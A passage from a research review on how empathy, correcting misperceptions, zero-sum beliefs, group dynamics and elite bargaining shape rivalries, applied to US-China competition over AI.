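The setting may partly explain why these results differ from those of Kertzer and colleagues. A treaty makes the other country look like a partner and gives people something to gain by agreeing, while a military move makes it look like a threat. If so, a teacher should start with a specific problem that both sides want to solve and discuss the rival's general intentions later.

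### Effort and accuracy

Advocates of empathy often assume that people who try to understand a rival will succeed. Historians can rarely test this assumption, because they seldom know for certain what a leader feared. Landau-Wells tested it with 839 Americans, using climate change and illegal immigration, two subjects on which researchers can ask people directly what worries them.

Half of the participants rated how much one of the two issues threatened them in nine ways, such as physical harm or loss of money, and reported which of ten emotions it aroused. The other half guessed how people concerned about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells condensed the nine ratings into three dimensions, marked out the region that the worried participants' answers occupied, and counted a guess as accurate if it fell inside that region. To see how accurate guesses would be by chance, she compared them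 with 500 sets of random answers.

People who thought the issue dangerous guessed better than chance. Those who didn't landed inside the target region less often than random answers did, although their misses were closer to it. Random answers scatter widely, so some hit by luck and others miss by a long way. The unworried participants were evidently trying, but they shared a mistaken idea of what worried people are like. Thinking about the other group's emotions first did not significantly improve the accuracy of anyone's guesses about threats. Accuracy was more closely related to a shared sense of danger than to shared partisanship or ideology.

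This is a problem for anyone who hopes that empathy can resolve a security dilemma. An American official who sees nothing threatening in missile defence especially needs to know why Chinese officials fear it, but is probably among the least able to guess. By the same reasoning, American and Chinese officials who both worry about losing control of AI may understand each other on that subject, but could still badly misjudge how the other side sees export controls on computer chips.

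The experiment doesn't show that sharing a fear gives people insight. Landau-Wells did not randomly assign who would be worried, and worried participants could do well just by giving their own reasons. Participants were also guessing about fellow Americans who had no motive to mislead them. Guessing about a secretive foreign government should be harder.

In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested much more broadly, in 25 experiments, whether trying to take another person's perspective helps people understand that person. Participants tried to read emotions from faces, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies and predict their partners' tastes. About two-thirds of the 336 people who read a description of one of the tests expected participants to be more accurate if told to take the other person's perspective. The researchers found no consistent improvement. Participants became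 less self-centred, but the judgments that replaced their own opinions were no more accurate.

The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Some could use any method they liked. Others spent about five minutes either writing about a day in their partner's life or asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

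| What the person did first | Exact predictions, out of 20 | Exact predictions the person expected |
|---|---|---|
| Used any method | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would give about 2.9. The drop from 4.9 to 4.0 could be due to chance, but those who imagined the other person's view did significantly worse than those left to themselves when measured by the average distance between prediction and answer. People who asked the other person did far better, though they still had to turn a spoken answer into a number.

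The groups did not differ significantly in how many predictions they thought they had got right, and people's sense of their own accuracy had little to do with their actual accuracy. So if officials finish an empathy course saying they now understand their rival, that is no evidence that the course worked.

Asking also helped only with the statements that the couple had discussed, partly because the researchers used statements that had little to do with one another. Still, a government that learns what its rival thinks about missile defence may be no better at predicting its rival's views on AI.

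In *Be Mindwise*, Epley draws the same lesson for countries in conflict. He warns that imagining the other side's view can drive opponents further apart, whereas asking and listening can bring real understanding. But the couples in the experiment had a great advantage over governments, because they could believe the answers they got.

### Correcting exaggerated beliefs

If imagining what the other side thinks is unreliable, a teacher can instead find out and report it. There is good evidence that this can reduce hostility between political parties, because their members often think the other side is more hostile than it is.

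In *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara (2020) studied 4,282 people in seven experiments and a survey. In competitive settings, people consistently thought the other group disliked their group's actions more than it did. Americans who made larger errors were also more likely to think that the other party was being deliberately obstructive. Telling people how wrong they had been reduced this suspicion, most of all among those who had made the largest errors. Ruggeri and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using a local division in each, and found broadly similar results.

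Mernyk and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, studied a more dangerous belief, that the other party supports violence. Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other party's support for violence, and its willingness to take part, by 245 to 442 percent. A brief correction reduced people's own support for violence by 34 percent in one experiment and their willingness to engage in it by 44 percent in another. About a month later, participants in the second experiment who had seen the correction were still less supportive of violence.

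These results are large for a few sentences of text, partly because they are proportions of a low starting level, and they only measure what people said in a survey. But they suggest that some people support aggression because they expect it from the other side, much as players in a stag hunt race because they expect a rival to.

This approach would be harder to use with rival states, because it depends on knowing what each side thinks. The researchers could find that out by surveying large numbers of anonymous voters, who had little to gain by lying. Only a few leaders know a state's plans for a powerful technology, and if those plans are aggressive, the leaders have strong reasons to hide them.

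A rival's assurance that it would hold back is weaker evidence the more likely an aggressive rival is to say the same. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is aggressive, and the rival then says it would gladly hold back. Suppose also that a peaceful rival would always say this. If an aggressive one would say it only 30 percent of the time, the government's estimate falls to about 11 percent. If an aggressive one would say it 90 percent of the time, which is more realistic for a government, the estimate falls only to about 28 percent.

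The dispute about China's ambitions shows why it is hard to infer a government's aims from its public statements. In *What Does China Want?*, David Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, and concluded that China's leaders are mostly concerned with stability at home, contrary to the common view that China seeks global dominance. One of the phrases they studied was the assurance that China has no intention of replacing the United States, but a government that did intend to would very likely say this too. Speeches are better evidence when leaders are addressing their own officials about practical matters, since misleading those officials would get in the way of policy.

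Accurate information about the other side may also be unwelcome. According to Abbe, Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than American observers see China, although American views may be growing just as negative. Some Americans could learn from a survey that the other side is more hostile than they thought. Teachers should therefore find out what each side believes, and what is true, before promising that the truth will be reassuring.

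Some useful facts about a rival are easier to establish than its intentions. In 2015 Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong and Alastair Iain Johnston ran a survey experiment in China on how a leader could make concessions in a territorial dispute without losing too much public support. Approval was higher if the leader accepted United Nations mediation, cited the cost of conflict to China's development or appealed to the country's peaceful identity. It was lower, especially among nationalists and hawks, if the leader backed down in response to American military threats. An American who only imagined being China's leader might well have guessed that a threat would be a good excuse to back down. Chinese respondents may be careful about what they tell a pollster, but it is hard to see why caution would produce this pattern.

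### Advice for officials

Abbe describes a "perspective paradox" in which competition makes it more important to understand a rival, but also brings the threats, fatigue and time pressure that make people rely on quick and biased judgements. Her main advice is to actively seek a rival's perspective by looking for information that could prove one's assumptions wrong, and to change one's mind when it does.

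The United States is not well placed to teach Americans how China sees the situation. Few Americans speak a Chinese language, and travel between the two countries has fallen since 2020. The American armed forces built up knowledge of other cultures in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, then let it lapse when priorities changed. Abbe wants steadier support for language teaching, study abroad and postings with other countries' armed forces. She also recommends courses on the history and culture of conflicts, and recruiting more people from bicultural backgrounds, who have practice in switching between two perspectives.

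Part of the training would be about Americans themselves. Research in cross-cultural psychology suggests that Americans tend to explain behaviour by character, whereas people in East Asia give more weight to circumstances. An American with this habit is likely to see a Chinese missile build-up as aggression and overlook what might have frightened China into it. But these are population averages, and no one can infer from them how a particular official thinks. Attention to circumstances also doesn't guarantee a charitable judgement, since Chinese observers see the United States very negatively.

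Abbe recommends several planning exercises. In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and works out why. In the "four ways of seeing", it writes down how each side sees itself and how each sees the other. The second exercise is a kind of perspective-taking, so a team that fills in the rival's half from imagination will probably repeat its own assumptions. It would do better to cite a source for each entry, preferably one from the rival country, and to treat entries without a source as questions to investigate.

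She also wants leaders to slow decisions down and make sure that staff get enough rest. Independent support comes from *Shooting from the Hip*, in which Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found that intuitive thinking favours retaliation and shows of resolve, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. They used an experiment with time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, a large analysis of texts by American Cold War officials and a case study of Ronald Reagan. More time allows people to find out something new, but it won't help much unless they do.

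A ministry could test such training cheaply. Before and after a course, officials could record how likely they think the rival is to take certain steps in the next six months. The ministry could then compare their forecasts with what happened, and with the forecasts of similar officials who had not yet taken the course. Unlike a questionnaire asking officials how much they had learned, this would measure accuracy.

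Better forecasts will not necessarily lead to restraint. Abbe's readers are American officers whose job is to deter China and, if necessary, defeat it. An officer who knows what Chinese leaders fear can use that knowledge to avoid provoking them or to choose the threat that will alarm them most. If a government would race even against a rival that held back, as in a prisoner's dilemma, understanding that rival may only help it race more effectively.

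## Weakening zero-sum beliefs and hostility between groups

Some people want to race however well they understand their rival, because they think any gain for the other side is a loss for their own. Suppose a government in the worked game believes that the two sides are dividing a fixed 10 points. Each side would then get 5 if both held back or both raced, and a side that raced alone would get all 10. Racing earns the government 5 more points whatever the rival does, and an agreement to hold back looks pointless because it gives both sides the same score as a race. Evidence of the rival's goodwill can't change this as long as the government believes the total is fixed.

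### Where zero-sum beliefs come from

The anthropologist George Foster, who worked in rural Mexico, argued in the 1960s that many societies see the world as zero-sum. Where land and livestock are limited and technology hardly improves, one family often gets richer at another's expense. A belief that was accurate when it formed can survive long after conditions change.

Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, looked for traces of such conditions in American families. They surveyed about 20,400 US residents, asking whether one side gains at the other's expense in trade between countries, and whether the same is true between citizens and non-citizens, ethnic groups, and income classes. People who saw one of these as zero-sum tended to see the others that way, so the researchers combined the answers into a single score. They also asked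 about the lives of each person's parents and grandparents.

People whose families had moved up the income rankings were less zero-sum, and it made little difference whether the rise was recent or several generations back. Immigrants were also less zero-sum, as were their children and grandchildren to a lesser extent. Black Americans were the most zero-sum racial group on average, and those with enslaved ancestors were more zero-sum than other Black Americans. People were also more zero-sum if they, their parents or their grandparents grew up in a county where slavery was common in 1860.

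Chinoy and colleagues also found a link with economic experience outside the United States. In a separate survey covering 72 countries, people held weaker zero-sum beliefs if their country's economy had grown quickly during the first 20 years of their lives.

These are associations, since researchers can't assign people different family histories. Respondents also judged their families' past incomes themselves, so people with a bleak outlook may remember their families as poorer than they were. The historical county records don't rely on respondents' memories, and they show a similar pattern.

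If experience produces these beliefs, a two-hour briefing is unlikely to remove them. Treating them as errors may also be wrong. Slave owners did gain at the expense of the people they enslaved, and a teacher who calls zero-sum thinking a fallacy will not convince people whose family history supports it. The teacher would do better to show how the case at hand differs.

People who think in zero-sum terms are more likely to support both redistribution, which is more popular among Democrats, and tighter immigration rules, which are more popular among Republicans. Zero-sum thinking explains disagreements within each party better than the divide between them. A lesson about shared gains may therefore be less likely than one about climate change to provoke the identity-protective reasoning that Kahan describes. People's zero-sum beliefs also vary by subject, so an official could continue to see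 trade as zero-sum but learn that an AI accident would hurt everyone.

### Negotiators who assume a fixed pie

Psychologists who study negotiation have watched people make a similar mistake and sometimes correct it within minutes. This mistake, called the fixed-pie bias, is the assumption that the other side's interests are directly opposed to one's own.

Suppose two states are bargaining over inspections of AI laboratories and exports of computer chips. The first would gain 8 from getting its way on inspections and 2 from getting its way on chips. For the second, the figures are 2 and 8. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 5. If each concedes the issue it cares less about, each gets 8. Negotiators call this kind of trade logrolling. A state that assumes its rival has the same priorities won't propose the trade, because it expects the rival to refuse. The two may also want the same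 thing on some issue, such as a hotline, and never find out.

Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most people start a negotiation expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many learn otherwise, usually within the first few minutes, and those who learn early earn more than those who learn late. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), they add that the important factor is how early a negotiator disproves this belief.

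However, many people never notice that they and the other side want the same thing. Negotiation's *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2003) describes an exercise in which both sides preferred the same outcome on two issues. In 39 percent of pairs, the negotiators failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the issues. Even those who did agree often thought they had beaten the other side. A diplomat who makes that mistake will misunderstand how a good agreement was reached.

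Practice at negotiating helps with only part of the problem. Thompson (1990), in *The Influence of Experience on Negotiation Performance*, found that people became better with experience at logrolling (conceding on issues they cared less about in return for gains on those they cared about more), but only if their earlier negotiations had offered opportunities for it. They improved much less at recognising shared interests. In *A method for examining learning in negotiation* (1992), Thompson reports that people got worse at recognising shared interests with practice. Telling them what their opponents had wanted limited the decline but didn't improve their logrolling.

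Thompson and DeHarpport (1994) had more success with feedback in *Social judgment, feedback, and interpersonal learning in negotiation*. Pairs of people completed four bargaining tasks. After each task, some received a full account of their opponent's interests, some learned only what the opponent had ended up with, and some got no feedback. The full account helped people judge their opponents' interests in later tasks and reach deals that were better for both. Learning only the opponent's result didn't help. Given the weaker results from 1992, full feedback looks useful but not dependable.

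Governments usually get only the less useful kind of feedback. They see the treaty their rival signed, but may wait decades for archives to show what the rival most wanted. Laboratory researchers can give a full account of each side's interests because they assigned them. A real state also has a reason to hide its priorities, since a rival that knows how badly it wants inspections can demand more in return. Still, a government can train its own negotiators without anyone else's permission. They could practise asking about the other side's priorities before exchanging offers, since learning them early is valuable.

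### What changes when the game has a different name

What a situation is called may also affect how people see it. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had American students play a prisoner's dilemma for money over several rounds. The researchers told half the students it was the "Community Game" and the other half it was the "Wall Street Game". In the Community Game, 67 percent cooperated, compared with 33 percent in the Wall Street Game. The researchers also ran a version with Israeli pilots and their instructors. Predictions based on the players' reputations didn't distinguish those who cooperated from those who didn't, and the people making them underestimated the effect of the name.

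This is a striking result, but it came from only 48 students. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists later experiments as well. These are the ones that compared similar names in a prisoner's dilemma:

| Names compared | Players | Extra cooperation in the "Community" version |
|---|---|---|
| Community and Wall Street (2004) | 48 | 34.6 points |
| Community and Stock Market (2012) | 448 | 18.5 points |
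| Community and Banker (2015) | 52 | −8.9 points |
| Community and Stock Exchange (2020) | 204 | 10.7 points |

With 48 players, a difference must be at least about 28 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 18.5 points, as in the largest experiment, any significant result from a study that small will exaggerate it. This game's name probably does matter, but perhaps only half as much as the famous result suggests.

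The evidence is weaker for games with more than two players. In the 2023 paper's own experiment, 188 people in Zurich decided how much to contribute to a group fund. They contributed more under the name "Community" than under "Wall Street" when they played ten rounds, but not when they decided only once. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) instead reports higher contributions under "Wall Street".

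In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) ran the largest experiment in the table and investigated why the game's name matters. The name had no effect when only one player had a choice to make, or when the second player moved after learning what the first had done. This suggests that the name changes what players expect of each other rather than making them kinder. Many evidently wanted to cooperate if the other player did, so they were treating a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt.

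Two governments in a stag hunt need to change expectations of this kind, but a new name may not be enough. In the laboratory, the experimenter gave both players the same name for the game. If an American president stopped calling AI development a race, Chinese officials might not notice, or might suspect a trick. A joint statement in which both governments used the new name would be more like the experiment, though either could sign it and keep racing.

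### A hopeful or a gloomy expert

Jing and colleagues (2017), in *War or Peace?*, tested descriptions of a real rivalry. In their game, two strangers each have a red button and 30 seconds to click it. If neither clicks, both get the maximum prize. Otherwise, the first to click pays a small cost and the other loses most or all of the money, with no chance to retaliate. The only selfish reason to click is therefore fear that the other player will.

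The first study involved 320 students in the United States, China and Japan. Chinese students struck at Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than at other Chinese, and Japanese students struck at Chinese opponents 25 points more often than at other Japanese. American students treated all three nationalities alike. The researchers then offered a blue button to those who had struck. Pressing it would cost both players a little but ruin neither. Most switched to it, which suggests they had wanted to protect themselves more than to harm the other player.

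In the second study, 127 American adults watched one of two CNN interviews, each two or three minutes long, about economic ties with China. Hank Paulson, a former Treasury secretary, was more hopeful in his interview than Peter Kiernan, a former Goldman Sachs partner, was in the other. Kiernan's viewers struck at Chinese opponents 13 points more often than at Japanese ones. Among Paulson's viewers, the gap was only 3 points and could easily have been due to chance. Kiernan's viewers were also about 1.1 points angrier about China's rise on a seven-point scale, but they weren't significantly less trusting of China's people or government.

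This result is tentative. The main comparison, between the 13-point gap and the 3-point gap, is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.067). Nobody watched a neutral interview, so we can't tell whether Paulson calmed people or Kiernan alarmed them. In a practice round before the interviews, the people who would later watch Paulson already struck less often at fellow Americans than those who would watch Kiernan. Jing and colleagues adjusted for that difference, but with so few participants, other chance differences could remain.

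The payoffs are another reason for caution. In the second study, each player received a bonus of $3 if neither struck. Otherwise, the first to strike received $2.50 and the other $0.50. If each player is equally likely to be first when both try to strike, a player who cares only about money does better by waiting only if the chance that the other will strike is below one in three. Kiernan's viewers expected 59 percent of Chinese players to strike, and Paulson's expected 51 percent. Even after the hopeful interview, expectations were far above one in three, so those who waited probably had reasons other than money, such as a sense of fairness.

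Reminders of economic ties also did little to reduce the sense of threat in Bell and Quek's surveys. A government shouldn't rely on hopeful interviews until someone has repeated the experiment with a neutral interview and perhaps ten times as many people. But the experiment's result gives officials and broadcasters a reason to ask what effect a gloomy account might have, especially if it is inaccurate.

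### Why groups compete more than individuals

The people in these games decided alone, but states and firms are groups. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) pooled 130 comparisons between groups and individuals in games where players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Groups were generally more competitive. The researchers attribute this to fear, because people distrust a group more than a person, and to greed, because people are more willing to take advantage of others when they act as a group.

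Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, told some of their 398 British students that they were playing against another person, and others that their group was playing against another group. Students made the competitive choice 63 percent of the time as individuals and 74 percent of the time as group members. The group players still decided alone, believing that a majority vote of about ten people would settle their group's choice, so thinking of themselves as members was enough to make them more competitive.

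These players expected worse behaviour from their opponents and reported more distrust. But the wish to earn more than the other side matched the pattern of competition most closely. In Grieco's terms, people acting for a group seem to have a higher *k*, which can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

Wildschut and Insko list several reasons why groups might be greedier than individuals. Members can support one another in a selfish choice, and nobody has to take the blame alone. They may also feel obliged to favour their own side, or tell themselves that they are being selfish for the group's sake. An official who would never cheat a neighbour may sincerely believe it is a duty to take advantage of a rival state.

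Players with more power also competed more. When one side had more control over the payoffs, it competed 80 percent of the time and the other side 65 percent, compared with 57 percent when power was equal. Learning about shared gains may therefore matter more for a leading state or firm than for one that is behind, although this evidence comes from students playing a single round.

Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues also found that the gap between groups and individuals was larger when group members made a joint decision and when the conflict of interest was severe. The gap was smaller when the opponent reciprocated both cooperation and competition than when the opponent always cooperated. Groups may exploit unconditional cooperation, so a government that wants to encourage restraint should probably make its own restraint depend on its rival's.

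The gap was also larger when the players could talk to each other, which complicates the case for dialogue. Talking may still help groups, but it seems to help individuals more.

People also behave differently when they have to answer to their own side. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015) had 236 female students discuss a prisoner's dilemma with an opponent over a video link for one minute and then make their choice. Some expected to discuss that choice afterwards with the others on their side of the room, while the rest expected to leave without meeting them.

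| Share of competitive choices | Expected to discuss the choice | Expected to leave privately |
|---|---|---|
| Playing for a group | 50% | 26% |
| Playing as individuals | 14% | 17% |

About half of the group players thought their teammates wanted them to compete, though they had not asked them. This was true whether or not the players expected to meet their teammates, but they acted on the belief more often when they expected to meet them.

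A negotiator may similarly take a hard line to satisfy a cabinet or board that would have welcomed a deal. It would help to find out beforehand what the cabinet or board would accept. Negotiating in private can also relieve some of the pressure to take a hard line, at least until someone has to approve the result. Experienced officials may react differently from students, but they answer to people who can end their careers.

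### Contact and shared tasks

If hostility comes partly from belonging to opposed groups, bringing the groups together might reduce it. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues tried this at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. They divided 22 boys aged about 11 into two groups, let each group bond separately, and then held a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The boys soon burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and films didn't help, and the meals turned into food fights.

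The researchers then arranged problems that neither group could easily solve alone. For example, they interrupted the camp's water supply and staged the breakdown of a truck meant to fetch food. The boys searched for the fault in the water system together, and pulled the truck with the rope they had used for tug-of-war. After several such tasks, the two groups were much friendlier to each other, and most of the boys chose to travel home on the same bus.

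The boys were right to see the tournament as zero-sum, since only one group could win the prizes. They became friendlier after the researchers gave them something else to do, without anyone correcting their beliefs about the tournament. The experiment therefore supports changing the situation more than teaching people about it.

Critics doubt even that. Michael Billig, a social psychologist, pointed out in the 1970s that the camp had a third group, the adults, who had the power to start and end the conflict. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry describes Sherif's earlier attempt in 1953, in which the boys made friends before the researchers divided them. The boys resisted the staff's efforts to set them against each other, some became suspicious of the adults, and Sherif abandoned the experiment. Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer (1983) found that competition produced little hostility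 among English scouts who already knew one another. These criticisms mainly concern how easily groups become enemies, but the evidence that shared tasks made the boys friends comes from a single camp, run by researchers who hoped for that result.

Also in 1954, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact between two groups should reduce prejudice when they meet as equals and pursue common goals. He expected a greater effect if laws, customs or institutions support the contact and if it leads people to see their "common interests and common humanity" (quoted in Tufts University's *Intergroup contact*).

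Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp tested these ideas in 2006 by pooling 515 studies, with more than 250,000 participants from 38 countries. People who had more contact with another group were usually less prejudiced against it, even when the situation didn't meet Allport's conditions. But most of the studies didn't assign people to contact at random. As the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Contact Interventions are Effective at Reducing Prejudice* explains, people with minority friends may be less prejudiced because unprejudiced people choose such friends.

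Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green therefore applied a stricter test in 2019, including only the 27 experiments that had assigned contact at random and measured the results after a delay. Lowe (2024), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, points out that the average effect was almost identical to Pettigrew and Tropp's. However, the effect was substantially weaker for ethnic and racial prejudice, and most of the evidence came from children and students. In the later version of his review, Lowe (2025) finds that contact which meets conditions such as common goals works no better than other contact, and that contact improves people's behaviour and attitudes more towards those they have met than towards the other group as a whole.

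Two experiments with sports leagues show how this can happen. Salma Mousa, a political scientist, worked with Christian footballers in northern Iraq whom Islamic State had driven from their homes. She randomly assigned teams either to stay all-Christian or to add some Muslim players. Christians with Muslim teammates became more willing to play in mixed teams and to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship award. Six months after the league ended, they were also more likely to train with Muslims. But there was little sign that the change extended beyond football, to attending a mixed social event or visiting a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city.

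Matt Lowe, who wrote the review, ran cricket leagues for young men of different castes in India. He randomly varied whether a player's teammates and opponents came from other castes. Players with teammates from other castes made more friends outside their caste, favoured their own caste less and did better in a trading exercise that depended on dealing with other castes. Facing opponents from other castes generally had the opposite effect on friendship and trade. Taking part in a league still reduced differences between castes overall, because the benefits of sharing a team outweighed the harm from competition.

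The cricket result suggests that not every meeting between rivals helps. American and Chinese officials arguing over export controls are more like opposing teams than teammates. They might get better results by working together to fix a flaw in software that both countries use.

It is less clear how long these effects last. *Can we really reduce ethnic prejudice outside the lab?* pools 123 comparisons, with 11,371 participants, made shortly after real-world contact programmes ended, but only 25, with 1,650 participants, made at least a month later. Attitudes were still better in those later comparisons.

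The effects of brief encounters between political opponents seem to fade faster. In a study published in 2022, Erik Santoro and David Broockman paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls. Talking about a perfect day greatly reduced dislike of the other party at first, but the effect faded over the following months. Talking about political disagreements did not reduce dislike at all. In *Why depolarization is hard* (2025), Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood pooled 77 attempts to reduce hostility between the parties, many of which used messages instead of meetings. The average improvement was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and it faded within two weeks. They also ran two large experiments, in which giving people several treatments or repeating them didn't make the effect much larger or longer-lasting.

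The change in the Iraqi footballers may have lasted longer because they spent a whole season together and could keep training together afterwards. A single workshop for officials from rival states is more like a video call, so its organisers should plan follow-up meetings before it takes place.

### What rivals can do without a common authority

Sherif's staff could cut off the water, and Mousa and Lowe could decide who played on which team. AI companies in the same country also have an authority above them. A government could require them to test one another's models or form joint teams to investigate accidents, so some engineers from rival companies would work together. This might need an exception to competition law, and the companies would still compete for customers.

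No outside authority can assign two great powers a shared task. They have to agree on one themselves, which already takes some of the trust that the task is supposed to create. The Soviet Union and the United States managed this with smallpox. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against the disease in 1958 and donated large amounts of vaccine, and an American doctor, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified programme from 1967. The campaign succeeded, but both countries kept building nuclear weapons throughout. One would expect this from Lowe's review, because the doctors may have come to trust one another but had no control over the weapons.

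A common danger does not always lead rivals to cooperate. In the Robbers Cave experiment, neither group could gain an advantage by leaving the other without water. But a state that fears a loss of control over AI may think it can solve the problem alone and still win the race. Cooperation is easier to justify when each side's safety depends on what the other does. For instance, if terrorists could do equal damage with a model stolen from either country, each country has a reason to want the other's laboratories to be secure.

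Other measures don't need a shared authority. A government can teach its negotiators to look for trades and common interests, and give them enough privacy to explore a deal. It can also stop describing its rival's gains as its own losses when they aren't. A government can do all this even if its rival doesn't, but reaching a deal still requires the rival to be willing to bargain and terms that would leave both sides better off.

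## Teaching leaders as well as the public

Most experiments on rivalry and trust use students, online workers or members of the public. But the speed of a technology race depends on a few people with direct influence on decisions, such as political leaders, officials, senior officers and company heads. They tend to be older, richer and better educated than the average survey respondent, and far more used to bargaining. A lesson that works on students could fail with these leaders, or vice versa.

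### Whether elites respond as the public does

In 2022 Joshua Kertzer, who had also worked on the perspective-taking experiments in China and the United States, collected studies that had run the same randomised experiment on ordinary people and on elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups responded significantly differently in 39 of the 162 comparisons (24 percent), and in 19 (12 percent) after a correction for the large number of tests.

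Kertzer's result is encouraging for anyone who has tested a lesson only on the public, but a difference between leaders and the public may still exist even if it isn't statistically significant. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) confirmed the main result but found that few of the treatments had clearly changed anyone's answers. This weakens the result, because a treatment that affects neither group will show no difference between them.

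| Comparisons | Number | Elites and public differed, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All those in Kertzer's analysis | 162 | 12% |
| After dropping unsuitable ones and combining similar ones | 90 | 23% |
| Only those that clearly affected the public | 28 | 43% |
| Only those that clearly affected elites | 30 | 63% |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the gap. Treatments chosen for their clear effect on one group tend to be those where chance inflated that group's response, so the other group will often look different. An experiment on the public gives a reasonable first guess about how leaders will respond, but it's worth testing the lesson on some officials before relying on it.

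Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of American elites and the public from 1975 to 2018, and found that much of the gap disappeared after adjusting for demographic differences. *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, takes this to mean that elites argue more from class and demographic biases than from expertise. That may go too far, since education is both a demographic characteristic and a large part of how people become experts. Still, Kertzer's finding is a reason to doubt that officials' views on a rival come simply from knowing more.

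Elites do seem to bargain differently. For *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues recruited 102 people with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy, including former members of Congress and State Department officials. The participants played an ultimatum game over a $100 lottery prize, in which one player offered the other a share and the other stated the least they would accept. If the offer was below that minimum, neither got anything.

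A purely selfish player would accept almost any offer. The elites demanded at least $31 on average, compared with $25 among 132 students who played the same game. They also offered more, $43 compared with $39. Their higher demands were a surprise, because the elites were also more patient and better at strategic reasoning, and people with those traits generally demanded less. Among the elites, those with more experience demanded more. Negotiators may learn to hold out for a better share, or those who give in easily may leave the profession.

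Three of the researchers, Emilie Hafner-Burton, Alex Hughes and David Victor, had argued in 2013 that experience makes elites decide differently from the students in most experiments, often more strategically. The bargaining game supports the claim that elites decide differently, but it also shows that more strategic people won't necessarily accept any offer that is better than nothing. The average student would have accepted $28, which the average elite would have refused, leaving with nothing. So an official who understands that an agreement on AI would leave both countries better off may still reject it as unfair. Elites don't necessarily reach fewer agreements, though, because their higher offers partly make up for their higher demands.

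Company heads may have unusual priorities too. Preuss and Reyes (2025) asked MBA students at an Ivy League university to divide earnings between other people. The students chose much more unequal divisions than the average American, and were around ten times as responsive to the cost of redistributing money. Dividing other people's earnings is very different from running an AI company, but if future executives are as sensitive to the cost of safety, a survey of the public will overstate their willingness to slow down.

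### Why a leading state may be hard to reassure

In research published in 2025, the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy argues that feeling powerful makes a country's leaders feel less safe, though one would expect the opposite. People who feel powerful depend less on others and pay them less attention, so they rely more on gut feeling and on what they already believe. In international politics, these shortcuts tend to make a rival look more dangerous.

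In one experiment, 1,434 American adults imagined leading a country whose neighbour might be developing nuclear weapons. Everyone read that, if the neighbour succeeded, it had a 10 percent chance of eventually using the weapons against them. Some also read that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour and had a 90 percent chance of destroying the weapons sites, while others read that it was much weaker and had a 5 percent chance.

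Those leading the powerful country rated the neighbour's intentions about a quarter of a point more aggressive on a seven-point scale. Their support for an attack was 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale, and they were more confident in their own judgement. Pomeroy had found a similar pattern among 880 adults in Beijing. Power had the greatest effect on those who already thought other countries were hostile to China.

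The attack was far more likely to work, which is enough to explain the extra support for it. The ratings of the neighbour's intentions are more surprising, because a weak country beside a much stronger one has an obvious defensive reason to want nuclear weapons, and a careful observer might have thought it less aggressive. But people who favoured attacking may have called the neighbour aggressive to justify it, in which case fear did not drive them.

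Pomeroy also used a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, including officials, legislators and military officers. Those who thought Russia had become stronger and more influential saw more of a threat from the United States, NATO and Ukraine. This is only a correlation, and people who accept the Kremlin's account may believe both that Russia is rising and that enemies surround it. Pomeroy controlled for membership of the ruling party, but plenty of people outside the party accept that account too.

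The third kind of evidence comes from 300 volumes of American diplomatic records from the Cold War. A computer analysis found that officials' words for a Soviet, Chinese or Viet Cong threat were more closely associated with their words for American strength than with their words for American weakness. At a National Security Council meeting in 1970, for example, President Nixon called the United States "the first nation in the world in strength" during a long discussion of Soviet missiles. This evidence is the least convincing of the three kinds, because a phrase like "our capability to meet the Soviet threat" puts words for strength and threat together without showing how anybody felt.

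Earlier experiments had mixed results. David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero found that people on the stronger side felt less threatened, and Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found that the military balance had no effect on support for an attack. Pomeroy's evidence is broader, but most of the effects are small.

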